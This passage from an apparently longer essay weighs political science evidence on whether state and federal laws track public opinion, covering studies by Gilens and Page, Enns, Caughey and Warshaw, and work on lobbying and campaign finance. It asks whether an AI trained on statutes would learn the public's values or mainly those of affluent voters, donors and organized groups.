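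Lax and Phillips had found the same thing across their 39 policies. State policy was more polarized than voters were: liberal states tended to go further left than their residents wanted, and conservative states further right. A value learner trained on such laws would overestimate how much Americans in different states disagree. Pooling the states might produce a decent estimate of national opinion, because errors to the left and right would partly cancel, which they couldn't do on the minimum wage. The learner would still be wrong about most individual states, and without opinion data it couldn't distinguish errors that cancel from errors that don't.

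### The long run

The most favorable evidence comes from Caughey and Warshaw's *Dynamic Democracy* (2022). The book combines academic surveys with questions from hundreds of archived polls to estimate how conservative each state's public was each year, and compares those estimates with changes in state policy. An earlier article from the project covers 1936 to 2014, according to MIT News. When a state's public became more conservative or more liberal, its policies later moved in the same direction. Even a large change in opinion had only a modest effect at first, but the effect accumulated over the years. States have also become more responsive to public opinion in recent decades, especially on economic policy.

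Opinion moved first and law followed, which supports McAdams on the order of events. The mechanism is also close to the one he describes. In *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, Grossmann (2023) interviewed Warshaw, who explained that most of the response comes from the party in power changing its position, partly for fear of losing, rather than from voters replacing it with the other party. In Virginia, for example, Republicans had resisted expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. They accepted the expansion after narrowly keeping control of the legislature in 2017, as polls showed it was becoming more popular. Warshaw said that gerrymandering, where a party draws district boundaries to protect itself, weakens this effect by removing the threat of losing.

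Grossmann also interviewed Steven Rogers, a political scientist who doubts that the threat is large. By Rogers's count, only about 11 percent of voters can name their state representative. Between 2001 and 2020, about 35 percent of state legislators who ran for re-election faced no challenger in either the primary or the general election. In one survey he cites, only 15 percent of state legislators thought voters knew whom to blame for policies they disliked. He compares legislators to drivers who slow down only where they expect a speed trap. Warshaw replied that nobody knows how much risk is needed to keep politicians attentive, and that a modest risk might be enough to produce the slow response he and Caughey found.

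The optimists found about the same match between policy and majority opinion as Matsusaka did. A 2024 review of *Dynamic Democracy* puts the match at roughly 60 percent across 72 issue areas. Rogers told Grossmann the figure was 59 percent, rising by about 3 percent a decade. Matsusaka also found 59 percent, but took it to mean that public opinion had not been the decisive factor.

Policy can follow opinion over decades and still fail to match it on any given day, partly because policy takes time to change. If a state closes 5 percent of the remaining gap between its policy and what its voters want each year, it will have closed less than a quarter of the gap five years after a change in opinion, and nearly four-fifths after thirty. A researcher who checks at five years will record a failure, while one who studies the whole thirty years will record a success. Warshaw told Grossmann that in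 practice the delays come from the many points at which someone can block a bill, and from the limited number of things a legislature can do in one session.

Another reason is that errors can cancel in an overall measure. A state's laws could be stricter than its voters want on both guns and marijuana, and its policies could still be about as conservative as its voters on average. A gap can also persist while the law follows opinion, as when the minimum wage rose with public support but stayed too low. The review of *Dynamic Democracy* mentions a similar lasting gap in the South, where economic policies remain more conservative than the public.

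The 50 to 60 percent figures apply to Nay's proposal if the AI treats the statutes in force today as a list of what people approve of. If it instead tracks how laws change over decades and infers only which way opinion has been moving, Caughey and Warshaw's results are encouraging. Hare and Monogan found something similar on a smaller scale. Support for their seven policies didn't clearly predict which states had them in 2014, once they controlled for things like ideology and party control. But it did when they also controlled for which policies a state already had in 2008, which suggests that the changes since then had followed opinion. This gives some support to Nay's suggestion that recent laws should count for more. It doesn't help much with his hope of attaching values to particular actions in particular situations, because we can't infer much about what a state's people think of any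 one law from the fact that the state has been getting more liberal.

### How low is 59 percent?

Matsusaka compares his 59 percent with the 50 percent that random policymaking would produce, as do many people who cite these studies. That is a reasonable starting point for yes-or-no issues, but legislatures don't decide at random. On Hare and Monogan's seven issues, a legislature that adopted none of the policies would have matched its majority 35 percent of the time on average, and one that adopted all of them regardless of public opinion would have matched it 65 percent of the time. The actual rate was 52 percent, which is 17 points above the first figure and 13 points below the second. Laws can still be useful evidence when the match rate is near 50 percent, because a learner can allow for how often legislatures fail to act.

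The yes-or-no coding is also crude. Matsusaka gives the example of capital punishment, where a state that allows it still has to decide which crimes it applies to and whether it covers minors. A state might count as matching its majority on the main question while going against the majority on all of these details. Strict yes-or-no coding would also record a failure for a state whose minimum wage is just ten cents lower than its residents want.

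Counting majorities also ignores how strongly people feel. Matsusaka points out that the majority's choice is best for the public as a whole if everyone cares about the issue equally. Suppose 55 percent of a state would mildly prefer to ban a religious practice and 45 percent would be devastated by the ban. A legislature that declined to pass it would count as failing its voters, though it may have understood their values better than the survey did. Nay could fairly say that some of the mismatches arise this way. But such cases are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches, since voters in all fifty states have wanted a higher minimum wage than they got.

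The choice of issues causes a more serious problem. Researchers can study only policies that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters ask about disputed issues, not whether burglary should be a crime. Most issues also drop out of the polls once the dispute dies down, often after the law has caught up with opinion. Including the laws that almost everyone accepts would surely make the match between law and opinion look better. But a full sample would also include thousands of provisions on licensing, procurement and tax that hardly anyone has heard of, where McAdams himself expects little or no connection with public opinion. Polls miss these provisions, as Nay points out, so nobody can check them against what the public thinks.

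## Whose opinion predicts national policy

State policy matches majority opinion only slightly more than half the time, but it might match some people's opinions better than others'. If legislators respond mainly to well-off voters, an AI trained on their laws would learn those voters' values and attribute them to everyone. Researchers have tested this mostly on national policy, and much of the American debate concerns a single dataset.

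### Matching surveys to federal policy

Martin Gilens, a political scientist then at Princeton, collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a specific policy change, such as cutting Medicare spending or giving the president a line-item veto. He checked whether the government made each change within four years. He excluded 84 proposals that it adopted only in part, which left 1,779.

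He also needed to estimate opinion at different incomes. Surveys use different income brackets, so he converted each respondent's income into a percentile of the income distribution. For each question, he fitted a curve relating support to the income percentile and its square (which lets the curve bend), then used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The estimate for the 90th percentile therefore draws on everyone who answered the question, which helps when a survey reached few people with that income.

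Researchers usually call people at these three points the poor, the middle, and the affluent or rich, but the affluent in this dataset aren't very rich. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn.

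### The average citizen at zero

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used these data to test whose preferences predict policy when the others are held constant. Their three predictors were support at the 50th percentile, representing average citizens; support at the 90th, representing economic elites; and the balance of positions among 43 prominent interest groups. A larger coefficient means that the chance of adoption rises faster with support.

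| Predictor | Coefficient when used alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences predict policy quite well by themselves, but the coefficient on those preferences falls almost to zero once the model includes the other two predictors. The coefficient for elites hardly changes. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on federal policy. The government adopted about 18 percent of proposals that one in five affluent people favored, and about 45 percent of those that four in five favored.

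The same model's results are also reason for caution about newspaper reports that the rich rule America. Its three predictors together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Proposals with at least 80 percent support among the affluent passed only 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for proposals equally popular with middle-income people.

A value learner has to reason in the other direction, from policy to opinion. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the same 1,779 proposals. The government adopted 39 percent of those that majorities of the middle and the affluent both favored, and 23 percent of those that both majorities opposed. Adoption therefore favors the first case by a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, a little below the ratio of two in McAdams's example. A learner that starts at even odds between the two cases should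 put the probability that both majorities favored a proposal at only 63 percent after it is adopted.

### Separating two groups that usually agree

Across the 1,779 proposals, support among middle-income people correlates at 0.94 with support among the affluent. This makes it hard to tell which group the government is following.

Suppose the two groups' majorities agree on 90 out of 100 bills, and Congress listens only to the affluent, doing what they want 60 percent of the time. The affluent will get their way on about 60 bills and the middle on about 58 (54 of the 90 shared bills and 4 of the 10 disputed ones). If Congress listened only to the middle, the figures would be reversed. A researcher can't tell from the 90 shared bills which group Congress listens to, and the 10 disputed bills are too few to be reliable. Even if Congress ignored the middle, the middle would win six or more of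 the ten by chance about one time in six.

Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's model was unreliable for this reason. He generated artificial data resembling theirs but set the true coefficient for average citizens at 0.41, more than half the figure for elites. When he ran the analysis on these data, it estimated that coefficient as essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. The published result could therefore have come from a country where average citizens have considerable influence on policy.

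Gilens replied that a high correlation makes estimates less certain without pushing them in either direction, and that the published margins of error already accounted for this. He also found two faults in the simulation. Bashir had computed outcomes on a continuous scale and then divided them into adopted and not adopted, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to about 0.30. Bashir had then kept only the roughly 5 percent of his artificial datasets that looked most like the real one, and the estimated coefficient in those averaged 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1 percent of trials gave a result near zero.

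Gilens seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it doesn't address a weaker part of the model, the correction for shared measurement error. If the wording of a question nudges everyone toward yes, measured support rises in every income group, and the groups look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated the size of this error by comparing similar questions from the same year. Correcting for it lowered the correlation between middle-income and affluent preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. Without the correction, the model gives coefficients that they consider implausible. Enns found that the results are sensitive to the size of the correction, and he thinks their estimate of the shared error is almost certainly too high. Since nobody knows the true figure, the near-zero coefficient for average citizens isn't firm evidence that they have no influence.

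### Who wins when majorities disagree

Branham and colleagues used a simpler method, counting majorities. The middle and the affluent were on the same side of 1,594 proposals, or 90 percent. Of the other 185, the affluent wanted 107 and the middle wanted 78. The affluent got the outcome they preferred in 98 cases (53 percent) and the middle in 87. The difference of 11 cases over 22 years, or about one extra win for the affluent every two years, could easily be due to chance.

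Bashir had found the same split, and Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), cites it as evidence that middle-income people do almost as well as the affluent. The split is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with elites.

Counting wins overstates the middle's influence, though, because most proposals fail and the middle wanted to keep the existing policy more often than the affluent did. The government adopted 37 percent of the proposals that the affluent favored and the middle opposed, but only 26 percent of those that the middle favored and the affluent opposed. This difference is on the edge of statistical significance. There are also fewer independent cases than survey questions, because surveys often ask about the same policy more than once. At least nine questions concern the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA),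 and each counts as a separate victory for the affluent.

The poor did worse. This table, also from Branham and colleagues, sorts all 1,779 proposals by which groups had a majority in favor.

| Groups with a majority in favor | Proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 19% |
| Middle only | 24 | 38% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20% |
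| Poor and affluent | 16 | 31% |
| Middle and affluent | 97 | 34% |
| All three | 881 | 40% |

Proposals that only the poor wanted passed slightly less often than proposals that nobody wanted, although that difference could be due to chance. Proposals that the poor and the middle wanted but the affluent opposed passed only a fifth of the time. Some rows contain few proposals, and 24 are far too few to show that the middle can do as well alone as the affluent can.

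The affluent didn't always push policy to the right. Branham and colleagues could classify 166 of the 185 disputed proposals by ideology. Among those that the affluent wanted and got, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal. One of the liberal ones was approval of the abortion pill RU-486, which most of the affluent supported and most of the middle opposed. The middle wanted 11 conservative changes that the affluent opposed, and got none of them. A developer who tried to undo the tilt toward the affluent by shifting the whole system to the left would therefore make some errors worse.

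### Democracy by coincidence

Gilens accepts that average citizens often get the policies they want, but he says this is because the affluent happen to want the same ones. *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) quotes his earlier statement with Page that ordinary citizens are often "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". If he is right, their success depends on the affluent continuing to agree with them.

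He was responding to Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), which argued that the preferences of the middle and the affluent coincide more than Gilens had allowed. The two groups were within ten points of each other on 82 percent of the questions. Even where they were further apart, they tended to rank policies in the same order. In Enns's example, 72 percent of the middle want more school funding and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 percent of the affluent. A legislature with time for only one of these bills would choose school funding whichever group it followed.

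Enns then estimated the chances that policies would be adopted if the government ignored the affluent and responded to the middle as strongly as Gilens thinks it responds to the affluent. For policies where the two groups differ by more than ten points, these estimates were mostly close to the ones based on affluent opinion.

His school-funding example also shows the limits of the argument. Most middle-income people want a higher minimum wage, and most affluent people don't. If Congress passes only the school bill, it has followed everyone's order of preference, but middle-income people still don't have the minimum wage increase they want. As with the state minimum wages, a value learner needs more than the correct order of preferences.

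Gilens answered that the coincidence isn't large enough to keep the middle satisfied, and that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns replied that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the proposals. He calculated that if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes from 1981 to 2004 would have been different. But some of those could have been important. Gilens mentioned raising the minimum wage and trade policy with Japan.

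Gilens and Enns also disagreed about proposals that never came up. Gilens argued that if the middle controlled policy, different proposals would be at the top and bottom of the list. Enns thinks the existing data contradict this, because the two groups tend to like and dislike the same proposals most. He concedes that this wouldn't hold if the policies that divide them never reach the agenda, because pollsters wouldn't ask about those policies. Gilens's dataset can't be used to test that possibility.

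Party may well matter more than income. Enns found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by at least ten points on 72 percent of questions between 1999 and 2002, while middle-income and affluent people differed that much on 18 percent. Policy over the following years tracked what strong Republicans wanted and showed no clear relationship with what strong Democrats wanted. This is about what we would expect, since Republicans held the House throughout and the presidency for most of that time. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, tested partisan and income bias together on 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. Training an AI on one period's laws could therefore give it the winning party's values instead of the nation's.

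### A paradox in the comparison

In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens also separated the groups without relying on the disputed correction for survey error, by analyzing only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than ten points. There were 723 such proposals for the poor and the affluent. Support among the affluent predicted adoption (coefficient 0.46), but support among the poor didn't (0.02). This agreed with the other analysis, so each seemed to confirm the other.

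The newest reanalysis, Enns's 2026 article, attributes this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Suppose there are four equally common types of proposal:

| Who is keener | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 60% | 80% | 50% |
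| The poor | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| The poor | 90% | 70% | 40% |

Among proposals that the affluent favor more than the poor do, adoption rises by ten points as support among the poor goes from 30 to 60 percent. Among those that the poor favor more, it rises by ten points as their support goes from 60 to 90 percent. But if we ignore the first column and pool the two groups of proposals, the adoption rate averages 40 percent whether 30, 60 or 90 percent of the poor are in favor, so the government appears to ignore the poor completely. In the same four rows, adoption still rises with support among the affluent.

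Enns found that, in the real data, proposals have a better chance of adoption from the start when the affluent are keener on them than the poor are. He tested Gilens's method on a simulated country with the same pattern but equal influence for both groups. The method gave a coefficient of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the published figures. When Enns reanalyzed the real proposals and controlled for which group was keener, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

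Enns warns against concluding that the two groups have equal influence. He ran another simulation in which only the affluent had any influence, and a corrected method still gave the poor and the affluent nearly identical coefficients. It did the same when only the poor had influence. This is partly because a Congress that listened only to the affluent would pass more of the proposals they favored more than the poor did, so a model that holds this difference constant discards some of the evidence of their influence. Enns concludes that the data can't show whether policy responds to any particular income group.

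He gives another reason to distrust the original method. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that federal policy ignored women's preferences or even went against them. This is hard to believe, because women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. The result disappears when he makes the same correction.

In an exchange published as *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether any of this changes the political conclusion. Gelman pointed out that Enns still finds proposals more likely to pass when the affluent favor them more than other groups do, which sounds much like what people took Gilens to be saying. Enns replied that he thinks it implausible that politicians track the difference between groups' preferences, so something else must explain the pattern, such as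 the views of business, the very rich or politicians themselves. He also doubts that the pattern is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a cut in Medicare spending. If the cut was more likely to pass because the affluent disliked it less, that was hardly an advantage for the 83 percent of them who didn't support it.

Enns may be right about what counts as an advantage, but a value learner would pick up the tilt toward the affluent whatever its cause. The tilt also extends to proposals on which majorities of the middle and the affluent agree. By Branham and colleagues' counts, when both majorities were in favor, the government adopted 44 percent of the proposals that the affluent supported more strongly and 35 percent of those that the middle supported more strongly. When both were opposed, it adopted 28 percent of the proposals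 that the middle opposed more strongly and 17 percent of those that the affluent opposed more strongly. These differences matter for a learner that tries to infer how much people care about something, but not for one that needs to infer only which side the majority is on.

Enns is more confident about the public as a whole. He found that general public opinion still strongly predicts policy after controlling for the positions of business and other interest groups. The finding is credible because public opinion is almost uncorrelated with what those groups want, so their effects can be estimated separately. But its correlation with affluent opinion is 0.95, so the finding is compatible with a government that listens mostly to the affluent.

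Another approach is to measure preferences by how people vote directly on policy. Enns describes a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that compared how California's richest and poorest neighborhoods voted on 77 policy issues with how state legislators voted on the same proposals. The study did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented. Its data come from one state and only from issues that reached the ballot, but using them avoids having to estimate opinion at each income level from surveys.

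### The same question in Europe

Researchers who have run versions of Gilens's test in European countries have usually found that policy follows the preferences of the affluent more closely than those of people with lower incomes. If money in campaigns explains this advantage in the United States, the advantage should be much smaller in Europe, where campaigns generally depend less on private donors. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2017) found the advantage in Germany, Schakel (2021) in the Netherlands and Mathisen (2022) in Norway. Lupu and Castro (2023) studied Spain, and Mathisen and colleagues (2023) pooled data from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Enns counts both among the studies whose results seem to agree with Gilens's.

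He also argues that many of these studies inherit Gilens's problems. Schakel and Mathisen both used the proposals on which groups differ, which can produce Simpson's paradox. The Spanish and pooled studies used the gap between the groups as a predictor instead, which causes a different difficulty. Let *R* be support among the rich and *P* support among the poor, and suppose the model is

chance of adoption = *a* + *c*(*R* − *P*) = *a* + *cR* − *cP*.

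Whatever the value of *c*, the coefficients for the rich and the poor must be equal in size and opposite in sign. If support among the rich helps a proposal, support among the poor must hurt it by the same amount in the model, even in a country whose government responds to both. Adding *P* as a separate predictor removes this restriction, but the result is the ordinary model with both groups in it, and the high correlation between them is a problem again.

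When researchers instead count how often each group gets the policy it wants, the European gap usually looks smaller. Persson and Sundell's comparison across countries, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, finds a small advantage for the rich. But Enns lists Elkjær and Iversen (2020) among the studies in which policy sometimes follows the middle or bottom of the income distribution more closely than the top.

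The European results make it unlikely that American campaign money is the main explanation for the pattern in Gilens's data. Either the affluent also have more influence over policy in countries with quite different campaign finance, or the method exaggerates their influence everywhere. The very rich could still buy influence in the United States that these studies miss, since a survey estimate for the 90th income percentile is poor evidence of what billionaires want. For the AI proposal, the European results mean that switching to the statutes of a country with stricter campaign finance laws wouldn't necessarily remove the bias toward the affluent.

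### How much of the error comes from the affluent

The affluent are a fairly small part of the problem for a value learner meant to infer what most people think. In Branham and colleagues' data, the outcome went against the majority of the middle on 834 of the 1,779 proposals. On 736 of those, or 88 percent, a majority of the affluent lost too. Most often both groups wanted a change and didn't get it within four years. Overall, policy matched the majority of the middle 53 percent of the time and the majority of the affluent 54 percent of the time. A learner that assumed the middle favored every proposal would have been right 59 percent of the time, more often than one that inferred the majority's preference from each outcome.

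An AI learning from enacted law can allow for legislatures' failure to act. But to correct for a bias toward the affluent, it would need to know which laws affluent people wanted, and it can't learn that from the text of a law.

The tilt is also stronger when we compare the affluent with the poor. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on 312 proposals, about 18 percent of the total. The government adopted 36 percent of those that the affluent wanted and 19 percent of those that the poor wanted. Pollsters had also asked about more of the first group than the second. As a result, 68 of the 92 disputed proposals that passed, nearly three-quarters, were ones that most of the affluent favored and most of the poor did not. A learner that took all 92 as signs of general approval would mostly be attributing the views of the affluent to the poor.

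Counting proposals doesn't measure how much is at stake in each one. NAFTA changed the terms of trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico, and the minimum wage sets the pay of many low-paid workers. The outcome of a few such issues could matter more to the poor than their agreement with the affluent on hundreds of others. If the affluent also keep some proposals off the agenda, the true rate of disagreement is higher than the rate measured in surveys.

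Because income groups usually agree, the tilt toward the affluent is also hard to detect. A system that had learned only the preferences of the affluent would agree with the middle-income majority on 90 percent of Gilens's questions, so it could score high on an ordinary test against national opinion. To catch the error, a developer would have to test it on questions where income groups disagree, using surveys that report opinion by income.

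## Lobbies, donors and copied bills

In Gilens and Page's model, the positions of interest groups predicted federal policy much better than the preferences of average citizens did. The groups' spending may have influenced policy, the groups may have backed proposals that were going to pass anyway, or legislators and the groups that support them may simply have agreed. A correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have looked for study designs that can.

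### Ninety-eight lobbying campaigns

The best-known stories about lobbying are about lobbyists who won, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by sampling at random from the issues lobbyists were working on. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active organizations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials to find out who was on each side, added up each side's resources, and followed every issue for four years.

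Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. When policy did change, the change was usually substantial (27 of 40 cases).

Money predicted very little. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying budget or campaign donations, got what it wanted between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. Baumgartner and colleagues think this is because rich groups attract rich opponents, and because they often team up with poorer ones. When telephone companies wanted to abolish a 3 percent excise tax on phone service, they paid for the campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to be its public face. (The tax survived.)

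Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources between the two sides. Where the side seeking change was much richer, policy changed on 5 of 12 issues, or 42 percent, about the same as the 40 percent for all contested issues. Where the defenders of existing policy were much richer, policy changed on only 1 of 7. This suggests that money is more effective at blocking laws than at passing them, but a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in six.

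A statistical model using more of the data gives a similar picture. These are its estimates of each side's chance of success after two years:

| What changes | Defenders keep existing policy | Challengers get at least a modest change |
|---|---|---|
| The side goes from relatively poor to relatively rich | 76% → 94% | 17% → 32% |
| The president's administration joins the other side | 88% → 29% | 24% → 6% |

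"Relatively poor" and "relatively rich" mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources compared with opponents. The administration's position mattered far more than money. After four years, the advantage of being rich had shrunk for defenders and disappeared for challengers.

Since presidents answer to voters, this is mildly encouraging for McAdams. But Baumgartner and colleagues recorded whether lobbyists got what they wanted, not whether the public did. They also found almost no relationship between how much attention an issue received and whether policy changed.

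The law a value learner trains on can favor well-organized groups even if their money had little apparent effect in these campaigns. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that existing policy already reflects the advantages such groups won in earlier rounds. Their example is the American student loan program of the time, in which banks collected fees on loans while the federal government guaranteed repayment. Bankers are better organized than students, so the program unsurprisingly suited them, and they only had to keep it. A study that begins after the program exists will find that the banks' money changes nothing, even though the statute the learner reads favors banks.

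This plausibly explains why money and outcomes were so weakly related, though four years of tracking can't show how the older laws came about. If this explanation is right, it supports Nay's suggestion that recent laws should count for more. It would be risky to infer from an old law's survival that the public still approves of it, or ever did.

The result also seems to conflict with Gilens and Page's. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile them by arguing that a few entrenched groups at the top have real influence, while everyone else's spending cancels out. But Baumgartner and colleagues had already tested a similar idea by counting how many organizations on each side appeared in *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. The count had essentially no correlation with success, and on 17 issues, organizations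 from the list opposed each other. A likelier explanation is that Gilens and Page studied proposals that pollsters had asked about, whereas many of Baumgartner and colleagues' 98 issues were too obscure for any poll.

Both samples include only issues that at least one lobbyist was working on. The Cato Institute's review of the book highlights its argument that money at least buys a chance to take part, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda. When a legislature never takes up a problem, an AI trained on enacted law can't tell whether the lack of a law reflects public indifference.

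### Meetings with donors

Donations are harder to study than lobbying budgets because donors choose whom to support. A senator who takes oil money and votes for drilling may have supported drilling before receiving the money. Conversely, if donors give mostly to undecided legislators rather than reliable allies, their donations may appear to have no effect even when they change votes.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, CREDO had found about a dozen of its own members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to attend. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of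 three similar offices and picked one from each group at random. The emails to those 64 offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors". The emails to the other 127 described them as "local constituents" and were otherwise the same.

The visitors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff at 8 of the 64 offices that knew they were donors (12.5 percent), but at only 3 of the other 127 (2.4 percent). If knowing this made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time. When meetings with the next most senior staff are counted too, the figures are 18.8 and 5.5 percent. The visitors got a meeting of some kind at similar rates, 48 and 43 percent, so being known as donors mostly helped them meet more senior people.

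The emails named no one and never suggested that the visitors had given money to the member in question. A large donor who knows the member personally would presumably do better. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that mentioning donors may instead have made the group seem more serious about the issue. Even so, only groups with donors among their members can send that signal.

Better access doesn't necessarily change the law. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, and the proportion was the same whether or not their offices had been told about donations. Several were from offices that never replied to the emails. Congress didn't vote on the bill. With so few cosponsors, the experiment was unlikely to detect any effect on legislation, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge.

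Access can change a legislator's impression of public opinion. Nay's case for preferring statutes to polls relies on legislators to judge what their voters think. If they spend more of their time with donors, their sample of opinion is biased before they draft anything. An honest legislator could vote as she thinks her district wants and still write the donors' views into law. This experiment makes that possibility more credible, but can't show how often it happens.

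### When the Supreme Court changed the rules

The best evidence on whether donations change laws comes from *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court held that governments may not restrict independent expenditures by corporations and unions. An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate, usually on advertising, that isn't coordinated with the candidate's campaign. At the time, 23 states banned such spending by corporations, and 15 of those also banned it by unions. The ruling forced all 23 to stop enforcing their bans, while the other 27 states had none. Because the Court imposed the change, researchers can treat it as something like an experiment.

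Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, report that independent spending then rose by 127 percent in the affected states and 48 percent elsewhere. To estimate the effect on laws, they compared each affected state with a weighted mix of unaffected ones. They chose the weights so that the mix closely matched the state's policies before 2010, and treated any gap after the ruling as the ruling's effect.

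From 2010 to 2016, the top corporate tax rate averaged about 4 percent lower in affected states than in their comparisons. In the eight states that had banned only corporate spending, the gap was about 8 percent. Laws on civil lawsuits also shifted in favor of corporate defendants. There was no clear effect on laws covering abortion, guns or the government's power to take private property. This makes the result more convincing, since a general shift to the right would probably have changed abortion and gun laws too.

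Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling but found no detectable effect on tax rates, tax revenue or special tax breaks for particular firms. They compared average changes up to 2020 in 21 affected and 27 unaffected states, and argue that this method is more robust because building an artificial comparison involves subjective choices. They also point out that Gilens and colleagues' effect is small. A 4 percent reduction lowers a 7 percent tax to about 6.7 percent.

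The disagreement is narrower than it appears. For most tax rates, Slattery and colleagues can rule out only changes larger than 10 to 20 percent. A 4 percent cut is well below that, so they go too far when they conclude that the true effect is zero. Both sets of results exclude a large effect. If corporate spending had transformed state tax laws, those laws would be a poor guide to opinion for a value learner, but it apparently hasn't.

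This could understate the influence of money in two ways. If the old bans did little to restrain corporations, as Slattery and colleagues suggest, lifting them would reveal little about how much influence corporations already had. Money may also affect laws by changing who wins elections. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2012) found that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning state legislative races by two to three percentage points, and a few extra seats can change which bills reach the floor.

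### Why so little money?

Spending on American elections is small compared with what governments control. *Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy* (Fordham, 2025) reports that billionaires and their families spent over $2.6 billion on the 2024 federal elections, nearly 20 percent of the total, which puts the total at a little over $13 billion. Federal spending over the same two years was roughly $13 trillion, about a thousand times as much, and that leaves out everything the government does by regulation. If donations reliably bought policy, companies would be passing up large profits by not donating more.

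In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found little relationship between donations and legislators' votes after controlling for fixed differences between legislators and between their constituents. For them, the puzzle is why organized interests give anything at all.

Share prices offer another test, because investors should bid up a company if they expect a politician it funded to help it. Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2013) compared companies that had donated to the winners of close special elections to Congress with companies that had donated to the losers. The winners' donors did better by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their market value. But the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo?* summarizes work by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch that found no systematic benefit to companies when a candidate they had funded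 won. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* likewise found that major rulings on campaign money had no apparent effect on the share prices of affected companies.

On balance, this evidence favors the skeptics on whether a typical donation buys a valuable favor. Akey's estimate is surprisingly large for donations that are usually small, and close special elections are rare, so I would not rely heavily on it alone.

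Small sums don't prove that money has no influence, though. A company that pays for a campaign to lower corporate taxes shares the benefit with every other company, so businesses are tempted to free-ride, just as Olson said consumers are. Gilens and colleagues add that a corporation may not have to spend much if officeholders know that it is watching and could spend more. In that case the threat of spending would affect laws without appearing in donation records.

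Donors also appear to time their spending. Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck* describes research finding that when a fatal school shooting occurs within two months of an election, donations from pro-gun political action committees rise by more than 2,800 percent and those from gun-safety committees by more than 900 percent, mostly in closely contested districts. McAdams expects legislators to follow public opinion most closely when the public is paying attention, but on guns, at least, organized groups also donate more at those times.

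### Groups with the public behind them

Gun laws provide the strongest recent evidence that donors influence legislation. *Loaded Chambers* (Iwasaki, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 years of state campaign-finance records with estimates of public opinion and an index of gun laws from 2000 to 2024. Donations from pro-gun groups led to looser laws where Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers, and donations from gun-safety groups led to stricter laws where Democrats did. Public opinion had no detectable causal effect in either case.

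They illustrate this with universal background checks for gun buyers. All 12 states where support is at least 90 percent require the checks, but only 8 of the 36 states with support between 80 and 90 percent do. A learner that took the absence of a law as a sign of public opposition would be wrong about the other 28.

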